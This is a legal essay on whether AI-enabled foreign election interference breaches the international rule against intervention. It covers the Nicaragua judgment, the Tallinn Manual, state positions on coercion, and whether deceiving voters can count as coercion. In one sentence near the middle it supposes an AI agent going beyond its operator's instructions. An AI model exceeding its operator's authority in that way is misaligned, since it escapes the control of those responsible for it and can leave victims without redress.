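# The non-intervention principle in international law and AI-enabled election interference

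## The rule against intervention and where it comes from

The non-intervention rule forbids states from interfering coercively in each other's internal or external affairs. Choosing a government is a standard example of an internal affair, so international lawyers usually begin with this rule when one state meddles in another's election. They developed it with armies, embargoes and the arming of rebels in mind. A government can now use artificial intelligence to send another country's voters fabricated speeches, cloned voices and invented news reports, and it is far from clear that the rule covers this. The answer depends largely on whether such interference is coercive. Coercion distinguishes unlawful intervention from ordinary influence, but states have never agreed on how to define it.

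The rule against intervention belongs to customary international law, which is unwritten law formed by what states generally do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter prohibits UN organs from intervening in states' domestic matters, but no article expressly prohibits states from intervening in each other's.

Kunig (2008), in *Intervention, Prohibition of*, credits the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel with first declaring non-intervention a legal principle, in 1758. Revolutionary France wrote the principle into a constitutional act in 1790, but two years later claimed a right to help any people struggling for liberty. European states accepted the principle only in the late nineteenth century, mainly because of the threat of military intervention in Latin America. Until the Second World War, it covered little besides forcible interference. It later expanded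 to cover economic, political and diplomatic pressure, largely through resolutions of the UN General Assembly. A 1949 resolution called on states to refrain from acts aimed at "subverting the will of the people in any State".

### How custom binds

The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out the accepted method for finding a customary rule. States must have a general practice, which is widespread, representative and consistent but need not be old. They must also follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call opinio juris. Evidence of opinio juris includes public statements, official publications and government legal opinions, so the papers that foreign ministries now publish on cyber operations carry legal weight. Silence can also be evidence of opinio juris, but only if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances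 called for it. A victim's silence about a covert operation it never discovered should therefore prove very little.

A customary rule against intervention can exist even though states often interfere in each other's politics. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, addressed this in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the leading judgment on the rule. It held that practice need not conform perfectly, as long as states generally comply and treat departures as breaches. It added that a state confirms the rule when it breaks it but pleads an exception to it. The Court noted that the United States had given political reasons for intervening abroad, such as another country's ideology or armaments, but had never claimed a legal right to do so.

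The conclusion has held up, although one might object that the reasoning behind it counts hypocrisy as evidence. States dispute the rule's content, but Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, finds that no state today challenges its existence.

### The 1970 declaration

The Court and most later writers rely on the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Its two main paragraphs on intervention differ slightly.

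In the opening paragraph, the UN General Assembly declared that no state may intervene in another's affairs, directly or indirectly, "for any reason whatever". It also condemned armed intervention and "all other forms of interference" against a state's personality or its political, economic and cultural elements. Coercion first appears in the second paragraph, which bars states from using economic, political or other measures to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights. That paragraph also forbids them to finance or incite subversive, terrorist or armed activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another government. The opening paragraph, read alone, might cover a hostile broadcast, but the second is much narrower.

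A General Assembly resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it can be evidence of what states believe the law to be. The record of the United States mattered here. It voted for a similar declaration in 1965 but called it a statement of political intention, not law. It made no such reservation in 1970, and the Court later noted the difference.

### The Nicaragua case

Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984. Five years earlier, the Sandinista movement had led the armed opposition that overthrew President Anastasio Somoza. The United States at first supported the new government with economic aid but ended the aid in 1981, citing Nicaraguan support for guerrillas in El Salvador. It then funded, trained and armed the contras, rebel groups fighting the new government. In early 1984, people paid by a US agency laid mines in or near Nicaraguan ports. The United States also cut Nicaragua's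 sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, stopped all trade with the country.

The United States said it was acting in collective self-defence of Nicaragua's neighbours. It lost on jurisdiction and withdrew, and the case continued without it. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation that prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter as a treaty. They therefore had to decide the intervention claim under customary international law, which applies to all states.

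In paragraph 205 of its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice set out two elements of prohibited intervention. The interference must bear on a matter that sovereignty leaves each state free to decide, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. It must also use "methods of coercion" in regard to that choice. The court wrote that coercion "forms the very essence of" prohibited intervention.

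The International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that US support for the contras broke the rule. The United States had intended to coerce the Nicaraguan government on matters within its free choice, and the contras intended to overthrow that government. It did not matter whether the United States also wanted an overthrow. An invitation from the opposition could not excuse the support, because any state could then intervene anywhere at the request of either the government or the opposition.

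The judges also held that arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force, while merely funding them did not. Funding was still "undoubtedly an act of intervention" (paragraph 228), and paragraph 242 lists financial support first among the acts that made up the breach. So a state can break the non-intervention rule by providing money alone. It would be rash to extend this to paid propaganda, though, because the money in this case went to an army.

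The Court left much open. It said it would define only the aspects of the rule that the dispute required, and it never defined coercion. It called coercion "particularly obvious" where force is involved but gave no test for less obvious cases. Nicaragua had argued that the lost aid, the sugar quota and the embargo together amounted to intervention. The Court replied in one sentence that it was unable to regard them as a breach of the rule, and it did not explain why such heavy pressure did not qualify.

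In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice had an opportunity to consider whether a foreign campaign of persuasion could itself be intervention, but did not do so. The evidence included a CIA manual on psychological operations, which described techniques for winning over the population. The Court examined the manual under humanitarian law because parts of it encouraged unlawful violence. Anyone who applies the judgment to disinformation (false or misleading information spread deliberately to deceive) is therefore arguing by analogy from a case about weapons, mines and funding.

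### Elections and the reserved domain

Lawyers usually define a state's reserved domain, or *domaine réservé*, as the areas in which it is free from international obligations and regulation. The CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, cites this definition in its entry *Prohibition of intervention*.

Elections are clearly among the matters the rule protects. Paragraph 205 of the Nicaragua judgment lists the choice of a political system as one of those matters, and many states make such choices through elections. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court described a state as free to decide "the principle and methods of popular consultation within its domestic order". The 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration likewise gives every state an inalienable right to choose its political system without interference.

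If the reserved domain is whatever international law leaves unregulated, it shrinks each time a state accepts an obligation. Kunig points to human rights, minority protection and immigration as fields where this has happened, and concludes that no permanent boundary is possible. The Court applied the same reasoning to voting, finding that a state can bind itself by agreement to hold free elections. Nicaragua had made only a political pledge to do so. But a state that signs a treaty requiring periodic elections owes the other parties a duty not to abolish them, and foreign pressure on it to hold the vote it promised may then fall outside the non-intervention rule.

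This weakens the protection of elections less than it might seem. Voters remain free to choose among candidates even when their state has a duty to hold a vote, and a foreign state that rigs the count interferes with that choice. A broken promise also does not give other states a general right to intervene. The judges said that even if Nicaragua's pledge had been legally binding, Nicaragua had made it to the Organization of American States, so the United States could not enforce it on its own authority.

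### Whose conduct counts

Only states, groups of states and international organisations can break the rule, and Kunig notes that this excludes private persons and companies, however much harm they do. A foreign billionaire or a freelance propagandist who deceives voters may commit a crime under national law, but the deception is intervention only if international law attributes it to a state.

The rules for attributing conduct to a state appear in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), articles drafted by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law. The conduct of a state's organs, such as an intelligence service or an army unit, is always the state's, even when officials acting in their official capacity exceed their orders. So is the conduct of bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they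 act in that role. Under Article 8, the main provision for everyone else, a private group's conduct is the state's if the group was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. A state can also adopt private conduct as its own afterwards.

Control is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua*, the United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped the contras, and had helped choose their targets and plan their operations. The International Court of Justice held that even this was not enough to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

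The United States still lost on intervention because funding and arming the rebels was its own conduct. A government that pays a private firm to interfere in an election might likewise be liable for the payment, even if nobody can show that it directed the firm's work. That would depend largely on whether the work it paid for was coercive. AI-run operations raise separate problems of evidence.

### Between force and sovereignty

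On a rough scale of seriousness, intervention falls between a simple violation of sovereignty, which requires no coercion, and a use of force. An armed attack ranks highest and is the only category that permits a forcible response in self-defence. The categories overlap, as the findings in *Nicaragua* show.

| US conduct | Use of force | Intervention | Violation of sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
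| Mining the ports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arming and training the contras | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funding the contras | No | Yes | No separate ruling |
| Unauthorised overflights | No ruling | No ruling | Yes |
| Aid cut, sugar quota, embargo | No ruling | No | No ruling |

The overflights matter for election interference because, if violating another state's sovereignty is unlawful in itself, the victim need not prove coercion. This rule is fairly well established for aircraft and soldiers, but whether it covers remote cyber operations is disputed.

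Rule 4 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law on cyber operations by a group of experts, says that a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The experts presented this as existing law. Wheatley's *Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning* describes the dispute that followed. Supporters of the rule cite the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice held that a British minesweeping operation had violated Albanian sovereignty, and incidents such as Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires in 1960. Opponents, including the lawyers Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, answer that the court cases involved a substantial military presence or control of territory, unlike code sent over a network. They regard sovereignty as a principle from which rules such as non-intervention derive,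 not as a rule that a state can breach. In 2021 a UN group of governmental experts affirmed that the non-intervention rule applies in cyberspace, but did not affirm a separate rule of sovereignty.

The United Kingdom is the best-known state to reject Rule 4. Jeremy Wright, then its Attorney General, said in a May 2018 speech that the government did not think the principle of sovereignty created any specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. On that view, non-coercive remote interference does not breach sovereignty, though it may break other rules. Customary law exempts a state that persistently objects to a rule while it is forming, but supporters of Rule 4 would presumably reply that this rule had formed by 1949, when the Court applied it to the British navy.

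Even if its supporters are right that sovereignty is a rule, it might not help much with elections. Wheatley accepts the rule but reads it as covering operations carried out on the victim's territory and remote operations that usurp a governmental function. On his reading, remote operations that merely interfere with such a function fall outside the rule, and he concludes that sovereignty does not solve the problem of election hacking. If he is right, messages aimed at voters from abroad seem even less likely to be covered.

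### What follows from a breach

A state that breaks the rule must stop and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not do so again. It also owes full reparation, which the International Law Commission divides into restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation for financially assessable damage, and satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or a formal apology. The first two are poorly suited to election interference, because nobody can restore the electorate's state of mind before the campaign and a lost vote has no market price. Satisfaction may therefore often be the most that a victim can realistically seek. In *Nicaragua*, the judges ordered reparation by twelve votes to three and left the amount for later, but Nicaragua withdrew the case in 1991 before they had fixed one.

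The more practical consequence is the right to take countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a wronged state may use to make the wrongdoer comply. States do not need this right to expel diplomats or refuse aid, which are generally lawful. They need it for acts that would otherwise breach an obligation to the responsible state, which can include disabling the servers behind an operation.

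Countermeasures are subject to strict conditions. The victim may act only against the state responsible, so if it blames the wrong state, its response is itself unlawful. It must first call on the responsible state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The response must be proportionate to the injury, may not involve force or infringe fundamental human rights, and must end once the wrongdoer has complied. Because a victim may also use countermeasures to obtain reparation, they may still be available after the election.

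Allies of a targeted state have less legal room to respond than the state itself. The International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's alleged interference in El Salvador could have justified proportionate countermeasures by El Salvador, but not by the United States. The International Law Commission later left open what "lawful measures" other states may take when a breach affects a collective interest. A small country facing a large influence operation may therefore have the right to respond but lack the means, and it is unclear whether better-equipped allies could lawfully respond on its behalf.

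## What counts as coercion

The best-known attempt to define coercion for cyber operations comes from a group of independent experts, who disagreed about parts of it.

### Rule 66 of the Tallinn Manual

Under Rule 66 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state may not intervene in another state's internal or external affairs, including by cyber means. Nineteen experts wrote the manual, and the CCDCOE, which led the drafting, says it represents only their views, not those of NATO or any state. They set out to restate the law as it stood in June 2016, without trying to improve it. Jensen, one of the experts, writes in a 2017 article, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, that more than fifty states took part in meetings to comment on the draft, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The experts did not have to adopt the comments, so the manual does not bind those states or show that they agreed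 with it.

Every expert had to accept the wording of each numbered rule, and the commentary records where they disagreed. For Rule 66, they agreed that coercion requires some positive action "designed to deprive another State of its freedom of choice" by making it do something, or hold back from doing something, against its will. They also agreed that coercion need not succeed, and that the target state need not know that another state is behind it.

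A majority thought that the victim need not know of the coercion. A majority also held that a coercive act can cause its effect indirectly, as long as there is some causal link.

Jensen and Milanovic differ on what the experts decided about intent. Jensen reports that the experts agreed that coercion requires it. Milanovic reports that only a majority held that view, and finds it hard to tell what the minority disputed, since all the experts had accepted a definition of coercion containing the word "designed". Perhaps they all agreed that a state cannot coerce by accident, and the minority doubted only that the state must aim at a matter reserved to the victim state. Jensen does record a split on that narrower point.

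In 2021 the CCDCOE launched a five-year project to revise the Tallinn Manual in light of state practice and states' published positions. A third edition does not seem to have appeared, so there is no newer Tallinn text on coercion. Just Security's page on Marko Milanovic, one of the project's general editors, describes the work as ongoing. His 2023 article may be an early sign of what the new commentary will discuss, though he would still have to persuade the other experts.

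### Demands backed by harm

Milanovic argues that much of the confusion about coercion comes from using one word for two different things. He calls the more familiar one coercion-as-extortion. The coercing state makes a demand about a matter that the victim state is legally free to decide for itself, and threatens harm if the victim refuses. It may then inflict the harm until the victim gives in. The victim still has a choice, but the threatened or actual harm heavily constrains it.

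Saudi Arabia and its allies followed this pattern in 2017, when they gave Qatar a list of thirteen demands. These included closing the Al Jazeera television station, shutting down a Turkish military base and scaling back ties with Iran. The coalition backed the demands with flight bans, expulsions and disruption of trade, and there was a threat to dig a canal that would cut Qatar off from the Arabian peninsula. The harm did not have to concern the same subject as the demand. A flight ban becomes a means of interfering with a country's broadcasting policy when the states imposing it will lift it only if the country closes a television station.

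Some of the demands are harder to classify. The coalition also told Qatar to stop its alleged interference in other states and alleged support for terrorist organisations. If Qatar was doing these things in breach of its obligations, it had no legal freedom to continue, and Milanovic concludes that pressure to make it stop would fall outside the non-intervention rule. He applies the same reasoning to sanctions that press Russia to end its war against Ukraine.

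The non-intervention rule has no exception for good causes, so a government that wants to keep using sanctions against aggressors has a strong incentive to insist that sanctions are never coercive. Milanovic thinks this incentive has distorted the whole debate about what coercion means.

How much harm a state must threaten or inflict is disputed. On the narrowest view, only force, support for rebels and anything else that states have specifically agreed on count. A wider view adds any breach of the victim state's legal rights, or the threat of one. Milanovic would go further and include lawful measures if the harm is severe enough. He compares them to blackmail, in which someone threatens to reveal a secret unless the victim pays. Revealing the secret may be legal, and so may asking for money, but many legal systems punish the combination.

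This is probably the most contestable part of his account. The International Court of Justice did not regard a complete US trade embargo on Nicaragua as intervention, and Jensen reports that the Tallinn experts agreed that unilateral economic sanctions are not intervention either.

### Control without a demand

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into the computers that add up another country's votes and changes the totals, so that the losing candidate takes office. The service makes no demand or threat, so the targeted government never has to decide whether to comply. Officials who believe the count is sound will swear in the wrong person in good faith. The operation works best if they never find out, because a government that knew would annul the result and rerun the election.

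Under the extortion model, this is not coercion. That would be a strange result for a rule meant to keep a country's political choices free, and states do not read the rule that way.

Milanovic therefore adds a second model, coercion-as-control, in which a state coerces another by materially depriving it of the ability to control a matter within its reserved domain. His domestic analogy is an official who seizes money from a person's bank account. The official may never threaten the owner, but the owner can no longer decide what happens to the money. Under the control model, the act itself must affect the reserved domain, as altering a vote count does.

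Milanovic finds support for this in law that predates cyber operations. The International Court of Justice treated US funding of the contras as intervention without linking it to any demand. Lawyers also widely regard premature recognition of a breakaway region as intervention, even if the recognising state asks for nothing. *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard treatise, describes coercive interference as "in effect depriving the state intervened against of control over the matter".

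Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany argue that election interference breaks the non-intervention rule even though it is not coercive. Milanovic answers that they do not explain what they mean by coercion, and that no state has proposed dropping the coercion requirement. Both sides consider altering a vote count unlawful, so their disagreement there is mostly about labels, but it matters much more in other cases. If a state's loss of control is enough to establish coercion, the law needs some way to exclude trivial and accidental losses, or the rule will cover a great deal of ordinary conduct between states.

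### Intent

Intent is seldom hard to prove in extortion, because a state must communicate its demand and threat for them to work. Even a bluff counts as coercion, since the required intent is to change the victim's behaviour, not to carry out the threat.

Under the control model, intent can determine whether an operation is coercive. Milanovic imagines that State A plants malware in State B's military command network. The malware also infects the servers of B's election commission and substantially disrupts an election. A meant to launch the operation but not to affect the vote.

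On New Zealand's published view, A has probably not intervened. New Zealand describes coercive intention as a critical element of the rule, and requires an intention to deprive the target of control over its sovereign functions. It allows intention to be inferred from effects, so B could try to show that the military target was a pretext. Germany also requires intent, because it thinks the rule would otherwise be "unduly broad". By contrast, Costa Rica's 2023 position, which the CCDCOE reproduces, is that it is enough for a state to intend to coerce, to employ coercive methods, or to act in a way that "eventually causes coercive effects". Read literally, that would make A responsible.

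There are reasonable arguments for and against requiring intent. State B's election suffers the same damage whatever state A intended, and an intent requirement lets every wrongdoer claim it was an accident. But intervention carries a greater stigma than a simple violation of sovereignty, and effects alone are a poor guide to which states deserve that stigma. Milanovic gives the example of a state whose pollution drifts across a border and forces its neighbour to take protective measures. The polluter has changed what its neighbour's government does, but it would be odd to call this coercion. He favours an intent requirement but accepts that the law does not yet settle the matter.

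How much this matters to B depends partly on the separate dispute about sovereignty. A state can generally violate another's sovereignty without intending to, so B may have a sovereignty claim even if A did not breach the non-intervention principle. If the United Kingdom is right that no separate sovereignty rule applies to remote cyber operations, B may have no claim under either rule. B could be left without a claim in the same way when an AI agent goes beyond its operator's instructions.

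### Undetected operations and failed attempts

A victim of extortion always knows about it, since it cannot give in to a demand it has not received. Milanovic suspects that the Tallinn experts who wanted to require the victim to know of the operation wrongly applied this intuition to other cases. On their view, altering a vote count would become intervention only when somebody discovered the malware, perhaps months after the election, and an operation that nobody ever discovered would never break the rule.

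That objection seems decisive, although none of the states whose positions Milanovic surveyed had addressed the point. A victim must know about an operation before it can demand reparation or take countermeasures, but there can be a breach without that knowledge.

Failed attempts at coercion are a little harder to classify. Qatar resisted until the Saudi-led coalition gave up, and Milanovic sees no reason why Qatar's resilience should excuse the coalition. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, made a similar point about cyber operations in a 2023 speech that Milanovic quotes. If coercion had to succeed, the same act could be unlawful against one state and lawful against another merely because the second had better defences.

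Under the control model, however, a state that blocks an attack on its election has not lost control of anything. Milanovic would still call the attack an intervention, and compares it to paying army officers to stage a coup that the government uncovers in time. The African Union also considers an unsuccessful attempt unlawful in its 2024 position. Australia's definition is harder to reconcile with this view, because it refers to means that "effectively deprive" a state of its ability to control sovereign matters. Even if an attempt breaches the rule, its failure reduces the injury and therefore the reparation due.

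### Severity

Hacking one voting machine is less serious than altering tallies or suppressing turnout in key areas, and some states consider severity when applying the non-intervention rule. Germany asks whether a cyber operation is comparable in scale and effect to coercion by other means. The United Kingdom considers overall scale and effect along with the other circumstances. Neither test specifies how serious tampering must be to count as coercion.

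Milanovic accepts that severity gives less certainty under the control model than under the extortion model. One of his own examples suggests that this is a serious problem. The United States restricts exports of newer microchips to China expressly to hamper China's ability to develop and produce them. The effects are substantial, and chip production is arguably a matter for China to decide, so the restrictions seem to meet every condition of the control model. Yet it is hard to imagine the United States accepting that they are unlawful intervention. Milanovic leaves the case open. If the restrictions are not unlawful intervention, the model needs limits beyond intent and severity.

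### How states define coercion

The official definitions below come from the collection kept by the CCDCOE and from statements quoted by Milanovic.

| State or body | What makes an act coercive | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Australia (2020) | It effectively removes a state's ability to control or decide inherently sovereign matters | Not mentioned |
| New Zealand (2020) | It is meant to take away a state's control over inherently sovereign functions | Required |
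| Canada (2022) | Its effects "deprive, compel, or impose an outcome" where the state has free choice | Implied |
| United Kingdom (2022) | It is forcible, dictatorial or otherwise coercive, and removes a state's freedom of control | Not mentioned |
| Austria (2024) | It seeks to compel a state to change its behaviour in its own affairs | Implied |
| African Union (2024) | It belongs to a policy designed to restrain another state's will | Implied |

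Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom define coercion mainly as loss of control. Canada includes both loss of control and compelled changes in a state's conduct, and gives an example of each. In the first, hackers disable an election commission days before a vote, which prevents many citizens from voting and influences the outcome. In the second, they disrupt a major gas pipeline and so compel a state to change its position in energy negotiations.

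The British position is especially broad. The Attorney General said in 2022 that the government should be ready to consider disruptive cyber behaviour coercive even if nobody can identify a specific course of conduct forced on the victim. Milanovic attributes this partly to the United Kingdom's position on sovereignty. A government that denies that remote operations can breach sovereignty needs a wider non-intervention rule to cover them.

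Austria's wording is closer to the extortion model. Austria says that manipulating election results could break the rule "if undertaken to compel a state to involuntarily change a government policy". Read strictly, this would exclude a state that rigs a foreign election to install a friendlier president, with no particular policy in mind. Austria probably did not intend that, but the example shows that a definition based on compulsion can be a poor fit for vote tampering.

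The United States has been more cautious about the control model. In her April 2023 *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*, Krass said that the test for coercion seems to be most clearly met when a state has actually been compelled to do something or refrain from it. She nevertheless classed the manipulation of election results as coercive. The two statements are compatible if a government that unknowingly installs the wrong winner counts as compelled to do so, but "compelled" then means much the same as "deprived of control".

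Krass also warned, in a passage Milanovic quotes, against relying on loss of control alone. Any disruptive cyber activity that affected certain activities of another state, "even unwittingly", might then become unlawful intervention. The malware that spreads from a military network to an election commission is an example. An intent requirement would exclude that case, and a severity threshold would exclude many minor ones. Her department also has an interest in a narrow rule because its own strategy includes disrupting foreign cyber operations.

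### Tampering with votes

Despite these disagreements, states agree that attacks on voting itself can violate the rule. The United States said in 2021 that an operation would clearly do so if it interfered with another country's ability to hold an election or manipulated its election results. Australia, Denmark and the Czech Republic also give manipulating results as an example, and New Zealand includes depriving a significant part of the electorate of the ability to vote. Milanovic found no state that denied that the rule covers at least some operations against elections.

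Agreement is particularly well documented within NATO, where allies repeatedly cite cyber tampering with electoral processes as an example of prohibited intervention. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarizes Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu's analysis, *International Legal Perspectives on Cyber Operations*. In early 2026, 17 of the 32 allies had published national positions, ten more were covered only by a declaration that the European Union adopted in November 2024, and Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. Kasper and Veersalu caution that the positions vary in detail and that silence on an issue does not signal agreement.

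The same caution applies more strongly outside the alliance. Milanovic noted in 2023 that the vast majority of states had expressed no view on these questions, and the African Union's common position has only partly filled that gap. Most of the evidence also consists of statements about hypothetical cases. The Department of Defense speech notes that outsiders can rarely observe what states do in cyberspace, which makes general practice hard to establish. Governments have also been slow to apply the rule to real events. Jensen noted in 2017, after the allegations of Russian interference in elections in the United States and Europe, that no target of Russian hacking had yet called it a violation of international law.

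## Whether deceiving voters can be coercion

States agree that changing a vote count can be unlawful intervention. They do not agree about lying to the people who cast the votes. The argument that such lies can break the rule has four premises:

1. The choice of a government belongs to a state's reserved domain.
2. Voters make that choice on the state's behalf.
3. A foreign state can take control of the choice away from them by covert deception.
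4. Taking away a state's control over a reserved matter is coercion.

Hardly anyone disputes that choosing a government is a matter reserved to the state, and the control model treats loss of control as coercion. Most of the disagreement is about whether voters act for the state and whether a deceived voter has lost control of anything.

### Three ways to lose by 2,000 votes

Suppose a candidate is on course to win by 10,000 votes. A foreign state that wants her to lose could make her lose by 2,000 in any of three ways. It could break into the counting system and delete 12,000 of her votes. It could send 12,000 of her supporters a false polling date, so that they miss the real one. Or it could release a fabricated video of her taking a bribe, which persuades 6,000 of her supporters to vote for her rival. (6,000 is enough because each switch costs her a vote and gives her rival one.)

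The three acts affect voters differently, although the law would treat them alike if only the result mattered. Deleting votes produces a result that the voters did not choose and could not have prevented. The false date stops her supporters from voting for her but doesn't change their preference. After the video, people still vote as they intend, but they would have intended something else if they had known the truth.

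The evidence also gets weaker across the three cases. A recount of paper ballots may reveal deleted votes. Investigators could compare the list of people who received the false date with turnout records, though some would have stayed at home anyway. Nobody can count the voters who switched because of the video, and some of them may not know that it changed their vote. The video is also the closest of the three to ordinary campaigning, since domestic politicians lie about each other too.

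These differences suggest that "deceiving voters" is too broad a category. The false date deceives voters, but it is more like deleting votes than like the video. Smulders (2026), in *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, quotes a similar view from Milanovic and Michael Schmitt, the general editor of the Tallinn Manual. They discuss a false announcement that a hospital has stopped taking COVID-19 patients. They would call it coercive if it was designed to make part of a state's crisis plan fail and directly did so, and they compare it to altering a vote count. A false polling date disrupts a state's plan for holding an election in much the same way. The best objection is probably that the polling stations were open and anyone could have looked up the right date.

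### Whether voters act for the state

The non-intervention rule protects states, and voters are private people. Willmer (2023), in *Does Digitalization Reshape the Principle of Non-Intervention?*, explains that lawyers have traditionally applied the rule to interference with governments and officials, and have not regarded voters as part of the state. On that view, a foreign power that deceives voters wrongs them as individuals but does not intervene against the state.

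Nicholas Tsagourias, whose work Willmer discusses, replies that a government gets its authority from the people, so the rule should primarily protect the people and the process by which they form their will. Willmer objects that this makes democracy part of a rule that is supposed to be neutral between political systems. If a government's authority counts only when it comes from the people, a cyber operation to overthrow a dictator might become lawful.

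The argument needs only the more modest premise that each state may decide for itself who picks its government. Many states have given that choice to voters, who exercise a power under the state's own constitution, much as a parliament does when it elects a prime minister. The premise favours no political system, since a monarchy that leaves the choice to a royal council could make the same complaint about a foreign state that deceived the council. New Zealand already seems to assume something similar when it treats mass disenfranchisement as intervention.

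Some scholars also object that posts on Facebook or Twitter cannot interfere with a matter reserved to the state, because private companies perform no sovereign function. Smulders answers that the test is whether the activity affects government functions, regardless of who owns the website. That seems right, because vote tampering would be no more excusable if a private contractor had supplied the machines.

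### Whether deceived voters lose control

One objection is that deceived voters still choose. Wheatley (2019), in *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare*, considers a case much like the bribery video, in which an intelligence agency fabricates footage of a socially conservative president engaged in unlawful sexual acts. He calls this manipulation, not coercion. On his account, coercing people means trying to leave them no choice but to do what the coercer wants. Voters who see the video can still decide for themselves, even if they rely on false information.

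Wheatley thinks a sustained campaign can be coercive. He compares it to gaslighting, in which an abuser gradually destroys a victim's trust in their own judgement, and to the English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, which requires a pattern rather than a single incident. He considers a campaign coercive if a reasonable observer would conclude that it aimed to leave the population unable to make a meaningful choice based on the facts.

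It is unclear when deceiving voters becomes coercion on Wheatley's account. He accepts that an outside power can hardly ever control another country's information environment, although he thinks social media is making it easier. So if a campaign must be capable of removing voters' choice to count as coercion, very few will qualify. But he also writes that a state behaves coercively when it intends to determine the outcome of another state's political process and acts on that intention. This would cover even a single video released just before a close election, since its makers intend to determine the result.

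Corn, in *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention*, reaches a broader conclusion by arguing that lawyers have made too much of the word "coercion" in the Nicaragua judgment, which mostly concerned armed force. In his view, the rule is meant to protect a state's free will, which fraud can defeat just as force can. Domestic law often treats fraud and force as interchangeable. At common law, a burglar who talks his way into a house has still "broken" in. English law has recognised larceny by trick since at least 1779. When a US grand jury indicted thirteen Russians and three companies over the 2016 election, the charges included conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the lawful functions of its government.

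Corn would apply a strong presumption that covert deception aimed at an electorate is intervention. One of his examples is a false report, on the eve of a close election, that a candidate has withdrawn. He would also require intent and consider the operation's potential impact. He would exclude influence conducted openly, because people who know who is speaking can take that into account and respond.

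Corn's analogies show that deception can be a serious wrong, which few people doubt. They are weaker evidence that international law already treats it as coercion. Courts and legislatures had to extend the law of burglary and larceny to cover trickery, and states would have to extend the non-intervention principle in the same way. Corn largely accepts this, since he presents his reading as one states should adopt. He also acknowledges that his examples are mainly American and that lawyers disagree about how much weight such general principles carry.

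Criminal law also traditionally distinguished fraud about the nature of an act from fraud about the reasons for doing it, and treated the first as more serious. Corn mentions the distinction only to say it is fading, but it fits the election example rather well. People with the wrong polling date do not realise they are giving up their vote, whereas people who believe the bribery video know that they are voting and for whom, and are mistaken only about a reason. The false withdrawal report is somewhere in between, since it makes a vote for the candidate look pointless.

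Schmitt is more tentative than Corn. In a passage Corn quotes, he writes that the covert nature of Russia's 2016 troll operation "arguably" deprived American voters of their freedom of choice. Corn complains that Schmitt does not explain how this fits stricter definitions of coercion. The Tallinn Manuals, which Schmitt edited, became more cautious. According to Smulders, the 2013 edition treated spreading false news to manipulate opinion on the eve of an election as an example of intervention. The 2017 edition instead contrasts coercion with persuasion and propaganda, on the ground that these only influence voluntary actions. This does not quite settle whether deception can be coercion, because the dispute is about whether a vote based on a foreign fabrication is voluntary in the relevant sense.

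Marco Roscini, another international lawyer whom Smulders quotes, thinks that deceiving voters is not coercion, because false information neither bends the target's will nor replaces it. Smulders reports that most authors reject such a categorical exclusion, and proposes judging each campaign by its scale and intensity, methods and intent, taken together. These factors are sensible, but they do not give governments a threshold for when deception becomes coercion.

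### Effects that nobody can measure

Even if deception can take control of an election, it is very hard to show that it did. The US intelligence agencies said in January 2017 that they had not assessed the effect of Russian activities on the 2016 outcome. Wheatley cites a newspaper report that Russian posts reached 126 million Americans on Facebook, but that figure does not measure how many votes the posts changed.

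Wheatley and Corn both fall back on the point that even a failed attempt can break the rule. This is convincing when hackers try and fail to delete 12,000 votes, because the effect of success is clear. It is less convincing for a fabricated video. If nobody knows how the video affects an electorate, it is unclear whether its makers attempted something that could have taken control. Experiments on persuasion, including persuasion by AI, can reduce this uncertainty but cannot show how a particular election would otherwise have gone.

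Corn's focus on potential impact also has the odd result that the same video might be intervention in a marginal constituency but only interference in a safe one, because, as he points out, a handful of deceived voters could change the result of a close race. A state that wanted to comply with the law would first have to estimate how close the race was.

### Corrosive or coercive

In *Did Russian Cyber-Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, Ohlin applies the extortion model of coercion, which requires a demand and a threat, and cannot clearly find either in the 2016 operation. Russia may have been implicitly threatening to be less cooperative if Hillary Clinton won, or warning her to take a softer line, but it is unclear that anyone made such a threat.

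Ohlin is willing to define coercion broadly, so that the threatened harm need not be illegal. He cites a 2012 case in which the US Supreme Court held that Congress had coerced the states by threatening to withdraw health funding it had no duty to provide. But he concludes that although the Russian operation was certainly corrosive to democracy, it is "genuinely unclear" whether it was coercive.

The control model avoids this difficulty because it requires no threat. But the US Defense Department's warning about relying on loss of control alone applies to this model, and it matters most for persuasion, because almost everything a foreign government says about an election might change somebody's vote.

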